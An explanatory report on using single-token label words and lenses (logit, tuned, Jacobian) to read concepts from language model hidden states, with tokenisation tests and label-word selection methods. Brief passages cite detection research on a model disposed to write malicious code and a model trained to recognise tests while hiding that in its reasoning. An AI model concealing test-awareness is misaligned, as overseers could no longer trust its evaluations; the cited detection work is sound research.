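# Reading concepts from language models through single-token label words

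## What a label word is and how it reads a model's internal state

A language model is a program that predicts text. It computes its output using long lists of numbers, and nobody can tell what a list means by looking at it. One way to interpret the numbers is to use words from the model's own vocabulary. To find out whether a concept such as deception is active inside the model, a researcher picks a word that names it, such as "trick", and measures how strongly the numbers at a given point favour that word. The chosen word is called a label word, and the mapping from concepts to label words is called a verbalizer.

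Safety researchers use the method to look for things a model does not write down. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found the words "secretly" and "trick" inside a model disposed to write malicious code, and "fake" and "fictional" inside models during some safety tests.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

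A program called a tokeniser cuts text into tokens before the model receives it. A token is a word, part of a word, a character or a byte, and a model's vocabulary is its full list of tokens. The largest version of GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, according to *interpreting GPT* (2020) by the blogger nostalgebraist.

GPT-2 replaces each token of its input with a vector, here a list of 1,600 numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of 48 layers. Each layer computes a correction and adds it to the vector. The vector that the model holds at one layer and one position in the text is a hidden state. (Many papers call it an activation, and call the running sum the residual stream.)

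After the last layer, the model turns its hidden state, a list of 1,600 numbers, into a score for each of 50,257 tokens. It first rescales the hidden state to a standard size, a step written "norm". Then it applies the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one row per token. To score a token, it multiplies each number in the hidden state by the number in the same position in that token's row and adds up the products. A token scores high when its row points in the same direction as the hidden state. Finally, the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

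A toy model with two numbers per hidden state and three words in its vocabulary shows the calculation without the norm step. Let the rows be (1, 0) for "good", (0, 1) for "film" and (-1, 0) for "bad", and let the hidden state be (2, 1). The score for "good" is 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2. The same calculation gives 1 for "film" and -2 for "bad". Raising e to these scores gives 7.39, 2.72 and 0.14, which add up to 10.24. Dividing each by this total gives probabilities of 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01.

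### Where the verbalizer came from

The practice of using a word to stand for a class comes from text classification. *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference* (Schick and Schütze, 2020) presents Pattern-Exploiting Training (PET), a method for classifying texts with only a handful of labelled examples. PET turns the task into a fill-in-the-blank sentence for a masked language model, which is trained to predict missing words. One pattern for predicting a restaurant review's star rating puts "It was ___." in front of the review. A mapping called the verbalizer assigns the words "terrible", "bad", "okay", "good" and "great" to ratings of one to five stars, and PET picks the rating whose word scores highest in the blank.

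Formally, a pattern P turns an input x into a text with one blank, and the verbalizer v maps each label l to a word in the vocabulary, with no two labels sharing a word. If M(w | P(x)) is the model's raw score for the word w in the blank, then the probability of a label is

q(l | x) = exp M(v(l) | P(x)) / Σ exp M(v(l′) | P(x)),

where the sum runs over the labels l′ only. Words outside the verbalizer drop out. In the toy model, a verbalizer that maps "positive" to "good" and "negative" to "bad" ignores "film" altogether, and the probability of "positive" comes to 0.98 instead of 0.72.

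PET also fine-tunes the model on its few examples, so its results do not isolate the verbalizer's effect. With ten labelled reviews, PET predicted star ratings with 52.9% accuracy, while ordinary supervised training reached 21.1%, about what guessing would give. With a thousand examples the two were nearly level, at 64.8% for PET and 63.0% for supervised training. The most likely explanation is that the pattern and the label words draw on knowledge the model already had, and that this matters most when examples are scarce.

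A follow-up paper, *Automatically Identifying Words That Can Serve as Labels for Few-Shot Text Classification* (Schick, Schmid and Schütze, 2020), made the restriction to one token per word part of the definition. It also introduced the multi-verbalizer, which maps a label to a set of words instead of just one. For example, the news category "Science/Tech" gets both "Science" and "Tech". Today, "verbalizer" usually means such a set.

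### From the output to the layers before it

PET scores words at the model's output. Nothing in the arithmetic demands that, since the hidden state after layer 12 has the same 1,600 numbers as the one after layer 48, and the unembedding matrix fits both. The *interpreting GPT* post consists largely of trying this out. Its author called the method the logit lens, after the usual name for raw scores, logits:

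logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h)).

In GPT-2, the early layers gave nonsense or crude guesses and the later layers gave better ones. After "an aut" in one sentence, a middle layer's guess was "oreceptor", but the model finally predicted the correct "oregressive".

The logit lens need not work on every model. A model could compute exactly the same outputs as GPT-2 but rotate its vectors at every layer, and the lens would then return gibberish. nostalgebraist offered two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. Each layer adds to the vector without replacing it, which tends to keep the same directions in use, and the usual training penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones. Some models depart from these tendencies. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that on BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's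 top word was often the input token in more than half the layers. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens systematically favoured some vocabulary items over others until the very end of the network.

Their remedy, the tuned lens, gives each layer a matrix A and a vector b that translate its hidden state into the form the last layer uses:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(A h + b)).

Training adjusts A and b to match the lens's probabilities to the model's final output as closely as possible. The lens is therefore good at predicting what the model is about to write, but for the same reason it may be unreliable for finding concepts in the model's intermediate computation.

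Gurnee and colleagues showed the problem on a prompt whose answer is "red" and whose unstated intermediate step is "Mars". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the model onward. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which they introduced in the same paper, gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". It has nearly the same form as the tuned lens:

J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J h)).

The matrix J measures how much, on average, a small change to each number in the intermediate hidden state changes each number in the final one. The logit lens is the special case in which J is the identity matrix.

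In the toy model, suppose that the later layers on average swap the two numbers. Then J turns (2, 1) into (1, 2), the scores for "good", "film" and "bad" become 1, 2 and -1, and "film" has the highest probability, 0.71. The logit lens would give "good" for the same hidden state because it leaves out the swap.

Which lens is best depends on the test. Gurnee and colleagues built six sets of prompts, each requiring a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the input nor the output, and checked how high each lens ranked that concept. The J-lens did best on all six, though only modestly better than the logit lens on two, and the tuned lens did worst. But the tuned lens was best at predicting the model's next token at every depth, and the J-lens was worse at this than the logit lens through most of the network. The concept test is the relevant one for label words, though Gurnee and colleagues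 also designed the J-lens and chose only concepts with single-token names. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, lists the restriction to tokens as a weakness of all three lenses.

The J-lens is also most useful in the middle layers. Its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model, and in the last few layers they show the predicted next token. When the same team told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, the J-lens at the token "ook", inside "crookedly", ranked "orange" first across a range of layers. In the final layers, "edly" ranked first.

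### How to estimate J

Calculus calls the table of nudges and effects a Jacobian. For a hidden state at layer ℓ and position t, a nudge can change the final hidden state at t and at every later position t′. Each such effect depends on the particular text, so the estimate averages them:

J_ℓ = average over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged over a thousand text sequences of 128 tokens each, sampled from text similar to ordinary pretraining data. Averaging is meant to remove what is specific to one context and keep the model's general tendency to produce a word. On Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens beat the other two lenses with as few as ten sequences.

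Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) explain in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that each sequence requires one forward pass through the model and one backward pass per number in the hidden state. After that, each reading requires one extra matrix multiplication. They also note that the published code sums over later positions, while the formula averages over them. If every pair of positions counts equally, the two differ only by a constant factor, which the norm step cancels.

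The same code skips the first 16 positions of each text, whose hidden states have unusual statistics. On Sonnet 4.5, skipping early positions brought no meaningful gain. *J Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that a J-lens did badly on GPT-2 at first, and that refitting J without early positions improved results by up to twenty times. The choice seems to matter for some models and not others, so anyone fitting a lens to a new model should probably try both.

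*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) showed that averaging makes J give most weight to directions whose effects are large, steady from one later position to the next, and consistent across contexts. A document's overall topic is steady in this sense, while word type changes from token to token. A concept can therefore matter a great deal in one context and still contribute little to J if the model uses it differently elsewhere. A newer variant, the J++-lens, sorts hidden states into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each, and weights the clusters by how well they reveal known intermediate steps. It still produces one matrix per layer and uses the same reading formula.

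A single label word can be scored without ranking the whole vocabulary. Multiplying W_U by J gives one vector per token, and a word's score is the dot product of its vector with the hidden state, up to the norm step. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) applies the J-lens to the model Minerva-7B, using a precomputed matrix and a set of single-token targets that represent the concepts. Such a set is a verbalizer. The study works with differences between scores because adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the first toy reading, the score for "good" minus the score for "bad" is 4, and adding a constant to both scores would not change that difference.

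### Trained probes, which need no word

The main alternative is a linear probe, a small classifier trained on hidden states. A researcher collects hidden states from texts with and without the concept, then fits weights w and a constant c so that w·h + c is high when the concept is present and low when it is absent. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) traces the technique to a 2016 paper by Alain and Bengio and places the lenses in the same family. A label word's score can then be seen as a linear probe whose weights are already trained, since they come from the model's unembedding matrix. It needs no labelled data, but it can only use directions that belong to words in the vocabulary. In the toy model, a probe trained on examples could learn the direction (0, -1), which belongs to no word.

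*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studied models that each carry a hidden concept from fine-tuning, and found that probes could identify the concept from hidden states even where a readout through the model's vocabulary did not show it. However, probes need labelled data, and Belrose and colleagues warn that a probe trained on true labels may learn to compute things that the model itself never computed.

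Probes and label words can also disagree because they measure different things. When Gurnee and colleagues told a model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was Python, the word "python" rose sharply in the J-lens, but a probe for real Python code, from which they had removed the J-lens directions, hardly moved. Real past-tense sentences moved a tense probe by six standard deviations but left "past" far down the J-lens ranking.

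### The other thing called a verbalizer

In this report, "verbalizer" always means a set of label words. Since about 2024 the word has also meant a second language model that takes in a hidden state and writes a description of it, as in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), contain an "activation verbalizer" of this kind. A describing model can write whole sentences, but it also has knowledge of its own. Li and colleagues found that a model given only the input text, with no hidden states, matched or beat the describing models on average in a standard factual test.

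Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) compared all these approaches in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They trained the model Qwen3.5-27B to add a § sign to its answer when it recognised a test, and not to mention the test in its reasoning. They then used each approach to predict the sign from hidden states just before the reasoning began. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a method ranks a random case with the sign above a random case without it, where 0.5 is chance level. The median AUC across four benchmarks was 0.717 for the best word-list readout through the J-lens, 0.661 for the best linear probe, and 0.632 for the best readout from an activation oracle, a model that answers questions about hidden states. Each figure is for the best of ten or more variants, which biases it upward, and on one of the four benchmarks all three methods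 were close to chance. Another word-based readout, through the same lens at the same position, scored only 0.531.

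## Which words are single tokens, and how to test them

A lens can score a word only if the word has its own row in the unembedding matrix. If a tokeniser splits "photosynthesis" into several pieces, such as "phot" and others, the word has no row and none of the three lenses can score it. The first step in choosing label words is therefore to check which words are single tokens, and it helps to know why a tokeniser's vocabulary contains some words and not others.

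### How byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary

Most language models use a tokeniser built with byte-pair encoding (BPE), a data compression method from 1994. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it for translation. Translation models at the time typically had a fixed list of 30,000 to 50,000 words and could not properly handle anything outside it. BPE gave them a fixed list of word pieces from which they could spell almost any word.

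The algorithm first counts how often each word occurs in a body of text and splits every word into single characters, plus a mark for the end of the word. Then it finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols, joins that pair into one new symbol wherever it appears, and counts again. Each joining step is called a merge, and the number of merges is the only setting the user has to choose.

The code that Sennrich and colleagues published runs on a tiny text containing "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. At the start, "e" followed by "s" occurs nine times, six in "newest" and three in "widest". Two other pairs tie with it, and the code takes the one it counted first. With "·" as the end mark, the ten merges are:

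| Merge | Pair | Occurrences | New symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | es |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | est |
| 3 | est + · | 9 | est· |
| 4 | l + o | 7 | lo |
| 5 | lo + w | 7 | low |
| 6 | n + e | 6 | ne |
| 7 | ne + w | 6 | new |
| 8 | new + est· | 6 | newest· |
| 9 | low + · | 5 | low· |
| 10 | w + i | 3 | wi |

At this point "newest" and "low" are single symbols, while "widest" is still "wi", "d", "est·" and "lower" is still "low", "e", "r", "·". If the algorithm kept going, "widest" would become a single symbol at merge 12 and "lower" at merge 15. The four words become whole in order of frequency, and a rare word stays in pieces because merging stops before the word is whole. A larger vocabulary allows more merges. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama 3's vocabulary is four times as large as Llama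 2's, so a word that Llama 2 splits may be a single token in Llama 3.

The ending "est·" became a symbol before any complete word did, because two words share it. BPE merges letters based only on how often they occur together, so its pieces need not mean anything. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, give the example of "unhappiness", which might be split into "un", "h" and "appiness". Feucht and colleagues show "northeastern" split into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which relates to north or east.

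To encode a new word, the tokeniser splits it into characters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. "Lowest", which does not occur in the tiny text, becomes "low" and "est·". The tokeniser can encode nearly any word this way, but a word becomes a single token only if the learned merges join all its characters.

### What else changes the cut

Most tokenisers today don't mark the end of a word. They attach the preceding space to the word, so " dog" with a space and "dog" without one are different strings, and each may or may not be a single token.

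*Mind the Gap* (2025) measured how much the space before an answer letter can matter on multiple-choice tests. Evaluations usually score these tests by ending the prompt with "Answer:" and checking which letter has the highest probability as the next token. Llama 3.1 has separate tokens for "D" and " D". Some evaluations put the space in the prompt and read "D", and others leave it out and read " D". On MMLU, a benchmark with questions from 57 fields, all 15 models scored higher with " D", and the difference was statistically significant for 13 of them. The gains were only 0.1 to 2.5 percentage points, but they moved Qwen 2.5 72B past Llama 3.1 70B Instruct into first place. On HellaSwag, another benchmark, Qwen 2.5 72B gained more than 11 points. The likely reason is that "Answer: D" in ordinary text becomes "Answer", ":" and " D", so the models mostly saw that sequence in training.

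For a lens in the middle layers, the right form is less obvious, because the lens reads a general tendency to produce a word, not the next token at one position. But most words in running text follow a space, and recent work uses the form with a leading space. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) attached an image encoder to a language model and used the J-lens to find which of the single tokens " dog", " grass" and " cat" each patch of a photo favoured. The *Jacobian Lens Playground*, a web tool for the J-lens, takes one token per field, with instructions to copy the word from the readout so that the space is included.

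Capitalisation can change how a word is split, because BPE treats "supports", "Supports" and "SUPPORTS" as unrelated strings and the rarer forms get fewer merges. *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) used the labels SUPPORTS and REFUTES with Llama-family models, whose tokeniser split them into "S", "UPPORT", "S" and "REF", "UTES". Word endings can also cause splits, as in Llama 2, where "directing" becomes "direct" plus "ing", so the base form of a verb is usually a safer label word.

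Whether a number is a single token depends on a rule that the tokeniser's designers set before any merging. Llama 3's tokeniser keeps up to three digits together, while those of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 split every number into single digits. "911" is therefore one token in Llama 3 and three in Qwen2.5, and "1984" is not a single token in any of them. A leading space may also stay separate from a digit. When *Mind the Gap* replaced the answer letters with numbers for Llama 3.1 8B, " 1" became a space followed by "1", so both ways of scoring read the same token and gave the same accuracy, 62.21%.

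Whether a word is a single token also depends on its script. GPT-2's BPE tokeniser and many later ones start from bytes, the units in which computers store text, whereas Sennrich and colleagues started from characters. An unaccented Latin letter takes one byte, a Cyrillic letter two and most Chinese characters three. There are only 256 possible bytes, so a byte-based tokeniser can encode any text, while a character-based one has no symbol for a character missing from its training text. But a byte-based tokeniser may leave a rare character split into two or more pieces, none of which is readable alone. Common words in non-Latin scripts can still be single tokens. The vocabulary of Llama 3 8B has single tokens for 正确 ("correct") and 真正 ("genuine"), both of which appear in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), a study of how four models judge statements to be true or false.

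### The test, step by step

So many factors affect how a tokeniser splits a word that it is easier to test the word than to predict the split. The test takes a few lines of code.

1. Encode the word in the exact form and position in which the lens will score it. If the word will follow a prompt, encode the prompt alone, then the prompt with the word, and check that the second list of tokens starts with the whole of the first. This catches a misplaced space. In Llama 3.1, "Answer: " with a space at the end gives "Answer", ":" and " ", but "Answer: D" gives "Answer", ":" and " D". The first list is not the start of the second, so bare "D" is the wrong token to score.

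2. Require exactly one token for the word. This catches "northeastern", "SUPPORTS" and every other split word. It often catches typos in the word list as well, since misspelt words rarely have a token of their own, as Kaplan and colleagues point out. Many tokenisers also add a marker at the start of any text. Leave the marker out of the count, or every good word will seem to have two tokens.

3. Decode the token, meaning turn its number back into text. Some tokenisers have a single "unknown" marker that replaces anything they cannot encode, and that marker passes step 2. So can a lone byte from a longer character, if the code picked out one piece by mistake. Decoding exposes both.

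4. Require the full word back, letter for letter. This catches fragments such as "phot", which code may have kept after throwing away the rest of the word. It also catches tokenisers that change the text before encoding it. The lower-case version of BERT, a masked language model from Google, turns "Polish" into "polish", which is a different concept.

5. Check that the token is not mainly the start of longer words. The last part of this section explains how.

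6. Repeat all of this for every model, and write down which words survive. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* did this for its true/false scores. It started with five written forms of each word (" true", " True", " TRUE", "true" and "True", and the same for "false"), kept only the forms that were one token in the model at hand, and recorded the surviving set for each run. Without this step, a list that works for one model can lose some of its words in the next, and a comparison between the two models would then rest on different words.

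Encoding a word is a better test than looking it up in the vocabulary, because the vocabulary can contain symbols that never occur by themselves. Sennrich and colleagues give the example of "safeguar", which their merges created on the way to "safeguard". Every "safeguar" in the training text then became part of "safeguard". A model gets no examples of such a symbol in use, so its row in the matrix would mean little.

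The practical way to test many words is to filter a frequency list. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) started from three public lists of English words, the largest with about 333,000 entries, and kept the words that each model's tokeniser encodes as one token.

A model may still write a word as several tokens even if the word passes the test. For example, "table" may be a single token, but the model can also spell it with "ta" and "ble". *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a model may write "Hel" and then "lo", although the tokeniser encodes "Hello" in the input as one token. Qwen3 models may likewise start the answer "Strawberry" with the token "S". Anyone who scores label words at the model's output should therefore check which tokens have high probability there, and mark free-form answers by the complete decoded word.

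A model may still have a concept whose word fails the test. Kaplan and colleagues took words that Llama 2 7B has as single tokens, split them artificially and looked at the hidden state of the last piece. For 93.2% of the words, that hidden state was closest to the original word's vector in at least one layer. Words that the tokeniser always splits have no such vector to compare with, so the team inserted the last piece's hidden state into a prompt asking the model to repeat the word. For 77.4% of these words, the state from at least one layer was enough for the model to do so. The model therefore seems to put the pieces of most split words back together, but the matrix has no row with which to read the result. The loss grows as names get longer, and a later section gives the measurements.

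### "Yes" and "no" in LLaDA and Dream

Kumar (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers*, describes a case where skipping the test would do damage that nobody might notice. Kumar used two language models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, to decide which labels apply to a text. Both are masked diffusion models, which learn by filling in hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one. For each label, the prompt contains the document, a question such as "Does this document express joy?", the word "Answer:" and one masked token. The score is

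u = log p(" yes") − log p(" no"),

where p is the probability the model gives each token in the masked place. If " yes" has probability 0.6 and " no" has 0.2, then u = log 3, or about 1.1, which favours the label.

According to Kumar, " yes" and " no" with a leading space are single tokens in both models, while the bare forms split into two tokens each, which "would silently corrupt the score". If the bare forms split into "y" + "es" and "n" + "o", for example, code that takes the first token of each word would compare "y" with "n". The scores would look normal, but they would measure how likely the model is to write a stray "y" or "n". Kumar's method then tunes a decision threshold on 200 labelled examples, which would fit the threshold to the bad scores and make the mistake harder to spot. Kumar's code therefore checks both words whenever it loads a model, and stops with an error if either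 takes more than one token.

The claim about the bare forms may not hold for every model. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* lists "yes" twice among the tokens that one neuron of Llama 3 8B suppresses, presumably once with the leading space and once without, so that model seems to have single tokens for both. Dream uses the Qwen2.5 tokeniser, and it would be a little surprising if that tokeniser split such a common word. Kumar's check is worth copying either way, since it takes almost no effort and doesn't rely on anyone remembering correctly which words are single tokens.

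In some software, this error happens by default and without warning. OpenPrompt, a library for classifying texts with label words, has a *Verbalizer* module that adds a leading space to each word by default, which is right for a word in the middle of a sentence. Its documentation asks for label words of one token each, but for longer words the default setting is "first", which scores only the first token. If the tokeniser splits "northeastern" as Feucht and colleagues describe, the user gets the score of "n".

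The first piece of a word is often a poor substitute for the whole word. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, tested this with 500 words that are single tokens in all five of their models. They cut each word in two, for example "airport" into "air" and "port", and checked whether the first piece alone pointed to the right word among the 500. It did so for 29% to 58% of the words, depending on the model. Guessing would be right for only 0.2%, so the first piece carries some information. But these were common words, and a first piece like "n" would surely do worse.

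### False friends

Some tokens pass the first four steps and still mislead. "Black" is one token and a complete English word, but it may also be the beginning of "black hole" or, in a tokeniser that splits the word there, "blackmail". Gong and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B a sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity can trap light. The expected answer is "event horizon", and the unstated intermediate step is "black hole". At layer 24 the J-lens ranked "black" eighth. A researcher with a verbalizer for colours would have taken this as evidence that the model was representing a colour.

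This problem arises partly because many tokenisers mark the start of a word instead of its end. In the tiny text above, the end mark separates "low·", the complete word, from "low", a piece that can start "lower" or "lowest". Tokenisers that put the space in front have only one token, " low", for both uses. In Llama 2, "direct" is both a word and the first token of "directing", so a high score for "direct" could reflect either word.

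Step 5 can be a simple count. A researcher runs the tokeniser over a large sample of text and checks the token after each occurrence of the candidate. The candidate is a complete word if the next token starts with a space or punctuation mark, and the beginning of a longer word if it starts with a letter. For example, if a tokeniser with front spaces cuts "lower" into " low" and "er", then " low" occurs seven times in the tiny text and is a complete word in five of them, or 71%. A researcher should usually drop a token that is a complete word in less than half of its occurrences.

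The sample should resemble the texts that the researcher wants to study, because how often a token is a complete word can change a lot with the subject. A token that is nearly always a complete word in news articles may mostly be the start of technical terms in chemistry papers. Longer words can also be important even when they are rare. Someone auditing a model for threats would want to know if "black" began "blackmail" even once in a thousand times.

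The count cannot distinguish a phrase like "black hole" from ordinary uses of "black", because " hole" starts with a space, just as " coffee" and " dress" do. Telling them apart requires the surrounding text or a method that can score the whole phrase.

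## Choosing the words that stand for a concept

Thousands of words pass the single-token test, and a researcher still has to choose which ones stand for a given concept. Between 2020 and 2023, text classification researchers compared ways to choose label words. They could easily check each choice by measuring how many texts it classified correctly. Hidden states have no correct answers to check against, so only some of the researchers' findings apply to them.

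### The concept's own name and hand-made lists

The simplest label word is the concept's name. It needs no data, but the tokeniser may split it. *Label-Aware Automatic Verbalizer for Few-Shot Text Classification* (Thaminkaew, Lertvittayakumjorn and Vateekul, 2023) could not use hand-picked words on a set of Tagalog shop reviews because "napakasama" ("very bad") is not a single token in its Tagalog model. Other names are too vague to score. DBPedia, a collection of Wikipedia texts sorted by type of subject, has a class called "NaturalPlace", for which *Pre-trained Language Models Can be Fully Zero-Shot Learners* (Zhao, Ouyang and colleagues, 2022) suggests "river", "lake" and "mountain".

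A name can also be too narrow. *Knowledgeable Prompt-tuning* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a question about speed and acceleration. A model that fills in a blank for the topic may assign a high probability to "physics", but a verbalizer containing only "science" doesn't count that probability.

A researcher can write a longer list by hand, but this takes judgement and leaves out words they don't think of. Gao, Fisch and Chen measured how much the words matter in *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners* (2020). They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a masked language model with 355 million parameters, on 16 positive and 16 negative film reviews from the SST-2 dataset. They added "It was ___." to the end of each review.

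| Word for positive | Word for negative | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| great | terrible | 92.7% |
| good | bad | 92.5% |
| cat | dog | 91.5% |
| dog | cat | 86.2% |
| terrible | great | 83.2% |

Ordinary fine-tuning with no label words reached 81.4%. *Pre-trained Token-replaced Detection Model as Few-shot Learner* (2022) also found that sensible words beat both "dog" and "cat" and the swapped pair on ELECTRA, a model trained to spot replaced words.

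In the "cat" and "dog" row, training on 32 reviews was enough to make the model write "cat" after a good review. Fine-tuning can therefore make up for much of the damage that a bad label word does, and most accuracy figures in this field were measured after fine-tuning. A lens reads the model as it is, without that correction, so results without fine-tuning are the better guide, though there are fewer of them.

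### Searching labelled examples

If labelled texts are available, a program can use them to look for words that go with each label. Schick and colleagues built such a search, PETAL, in the paper that introduced multi-verbalizers. It works in three steps.

1. Drop every token that is not a real word or has fewer than two letters, and keep the 10,000 that occur most often in the task's unlabelled texts.
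2. For each label, keep the 1,000 words that the model finds most probable in the blank across the texts with that label.
3. Score how well each remaining word separates the texts with the label from all the others, and keep the best few.

The score in step 3 is a likelihood ratio. For a candidate word t and a text x, let q(1 | x) be the probability that the model gives t in the blank, and let q(0 | x) = 1 − q(1 | x). Let y be 1 if the text has the label and 0 if not. The best word has the lowest

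L(t) = − Σ s(y) · log [ q(y | x) / q(1 − y | x) ],

where the sum runs over the labelled texts. The weight s(y) is 1 for texts with the label. For the others it is the number of texts with the label divided by the number without, so that both groups count equally.

Cross-entropy, an alternative that uses log q(y | x) without the division, fails because any single word is improbable in any blank. For texts without the label, q(0 | x) is therefore close to 1 and its logarithm close to 0, so these texts contribute almost nothing to the loss. Suppose that "the" has probability 0.05 in one business text and in one other text, while "property" has 0.01 in the business text and 0.0001 in the other. The word with the lower loss is chosen. Under cross-entropy that is "the", with a loss of 3.05 against 4.61 for "property". Under the likelihood ratio it is "property", with −4.62 against exactly 0 for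 "the".

The same thing happened with real data. Schick and colleagues used five examples for each of the ten topics in Yahoo Questions. For business, cross-entropy gave "reader", "Your" and "the", while the likelihood ratio gave "estate", "property" and "finance". The search did worse on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For "neither", it returned "she", "he", "both" and "god". That label has no natural name, and the search could not find a substitute with only 50 examples.

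The search by Gao and colleagues is simpler but takes more computation. For each class, they list the words that are most probable in the blank. They try combinations of these words and keep the ones that classify the training examples best before any fine-tuning. They then fine-tune a model for each remaining combination and choose the one that does best on a second small labelled set. For film reviews, the top pair was "irresistible" and "pathetic". For judging whether one sentence follows from another, one of the words was "Hi". Gao and colleagues warn that a search guided by about 32 examples easily overfits.

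*Automatic Multi-Label Prompting* (Wang, Xu and McAuley, 2022) introduces AMuLaP, a method that chooses label words without fine-tuning. It averages the model's probabilities over the examples of each class, assigns every token to the class where its average is highest, and keeps the top tokens for each class. Without the assignment step, "good" would have been among the ten most likely words for both positive and negative film reviews. The method can still pick meaningless label words. For pairs of sentences with the same meaning, one of them was the end-of-text marker.

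AMuLaP also returns words that are merely common. In the experiments by Thaminkaew and colleagues, its best words for business news included "to", "50" and "2020". Their label-aware verbalizer puts the class name and the word "and" before the blank. For "Feather is ___", a model may predict "king", "good" and "strong", but for "Feather is light and ___" it predicts "fluffy", "smooth" and "soft". For business news the method found "money" and "profit", but also "family" and "entertainment", so some of its words are associated with the concept without naming it.

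### Expanding a name without labels

Two methods start from the name and need no labelled texts. NPPrompt, by Zhao and colleagues, looks up the name's vector in the model's embedding matrix, the table that turns input tokens into vectors, and picks the tokens with the closest vectors. It measures closeness by cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. The similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In the toy model, "good" and "film" have similarity 0, and "good" and "bad" have −1.

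In RoBERTa-large, the nearest neighbours of " sports" are " Sports" (0.77), " sport" (0.75), " sporting" (0.68) and " athletics" (0.65). Most are forms of the same word, so they add little. Words with related but different meanings can also be close together. In a Thai model, Thaminkaew and colleagues found "doubt", "ask" and "answer" nearest to "question".

Without any fine-tuning, NPPrompt averaged 90.0% on four datasets, compared with 82.7% for hand-picked words. This comparison somewhat favours NPPrompt, because Zhao and colleagues report its best result over different numbers of neighbours. Its average also depends heavily on the model. With five other models, it ranged from 67.1% for BERT-base to 82.7% for RoBERTa-base.

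Knowledgeable prompt-tuning, by Hu and colleagues, takes its words from outside the model. For topics it uses Related Words, a website that combines several dictionaries and word databases, and for reviews it uses lists of positive and negative words. The raw lists are long and noisy. The one for politics, for example, includes "aristotle". Two filters clean the lists using 200 unlabelled texts. The first drops the half of the words to which the model gives the lowest probability in the blank. The second drops words whose probability varies across the texts as closely in step with another class name's as with their own class name's.

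On five datasets without any training, the class name alone averaged 70.7%, the raw lists 67.8%, and the full method 82.6%. Much of that gain came from calibration, which divides each word's probability by its average over the unlabelled texts so that common words don't score highly just because they are common. The class name with calibration reached 79.0%, so the extra words account for the remaining 3.6 points. Because calibration concerns how scores are combined, a calibrated single word is the fairer baseline for a longer list.

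The lists contained many words of more than one token, for which Hu and colleagues averaged the scores of the tokens. Removing these words made no consistent difference. This suggests that single-token words are enough for broad concepts such as "sports", which have plenty of them. It does not help with a narrow concept whose only name has several tokens.

### How much the search gained

In *Boosting Prompt-Based Self-Training With Mapping-Free Automatic Verbalizer for Multi-Class Classification*, Kho, Kim and Kang (2023) compared AMuLaP with one hand-picked word per class on five datasets. On a dataset that sorts questions into 22 types, AMuLaP scored 64.6% and the hand-picked words scored 84.4%. This result is not unusual compared with the other studies. All the models below are versions of RoBERTa or similar masked models, and the scores are averages over the datasets named.

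| Study | Test | Examples | Hand-picked words or class name | Searched words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schick and colleagues | 4 datasets, fine-tuned | 50 in all | 69.1 | 66.4 (PETAL) |
| Gao and colleagues | 4 datasets, fine-tuned | 16 per class | 82.3 | 82.8 (own search) |
| Wang and colleagues | GLUE language tests, no fine-tuning | 16 per class | 50.2 | 52.9 (AMuLaP) |
| Wang and colleagues | GLUE, fine-tuned | 16 per class | 64.3 | 66.8 (AMuLaP) |
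| Hu and colleagues | 5 datasets, fine-tuned | 1 per class | 81.9 | 56.2 (PETAL) |
| Hu and colleagues | 5 datasets, fine-tuned | 20 per class | 87.6 | 85.9 (PETAL) |
| Kho and colleagues | 5 datasets, fine-tuned | 8 to 16 per class | 65.8 | 58.7 (AMuLaP) |
| Thaminkaew and colleagues | 4 languages, fine-tuned | 4 per class | 57 | 62 (label-aware) |

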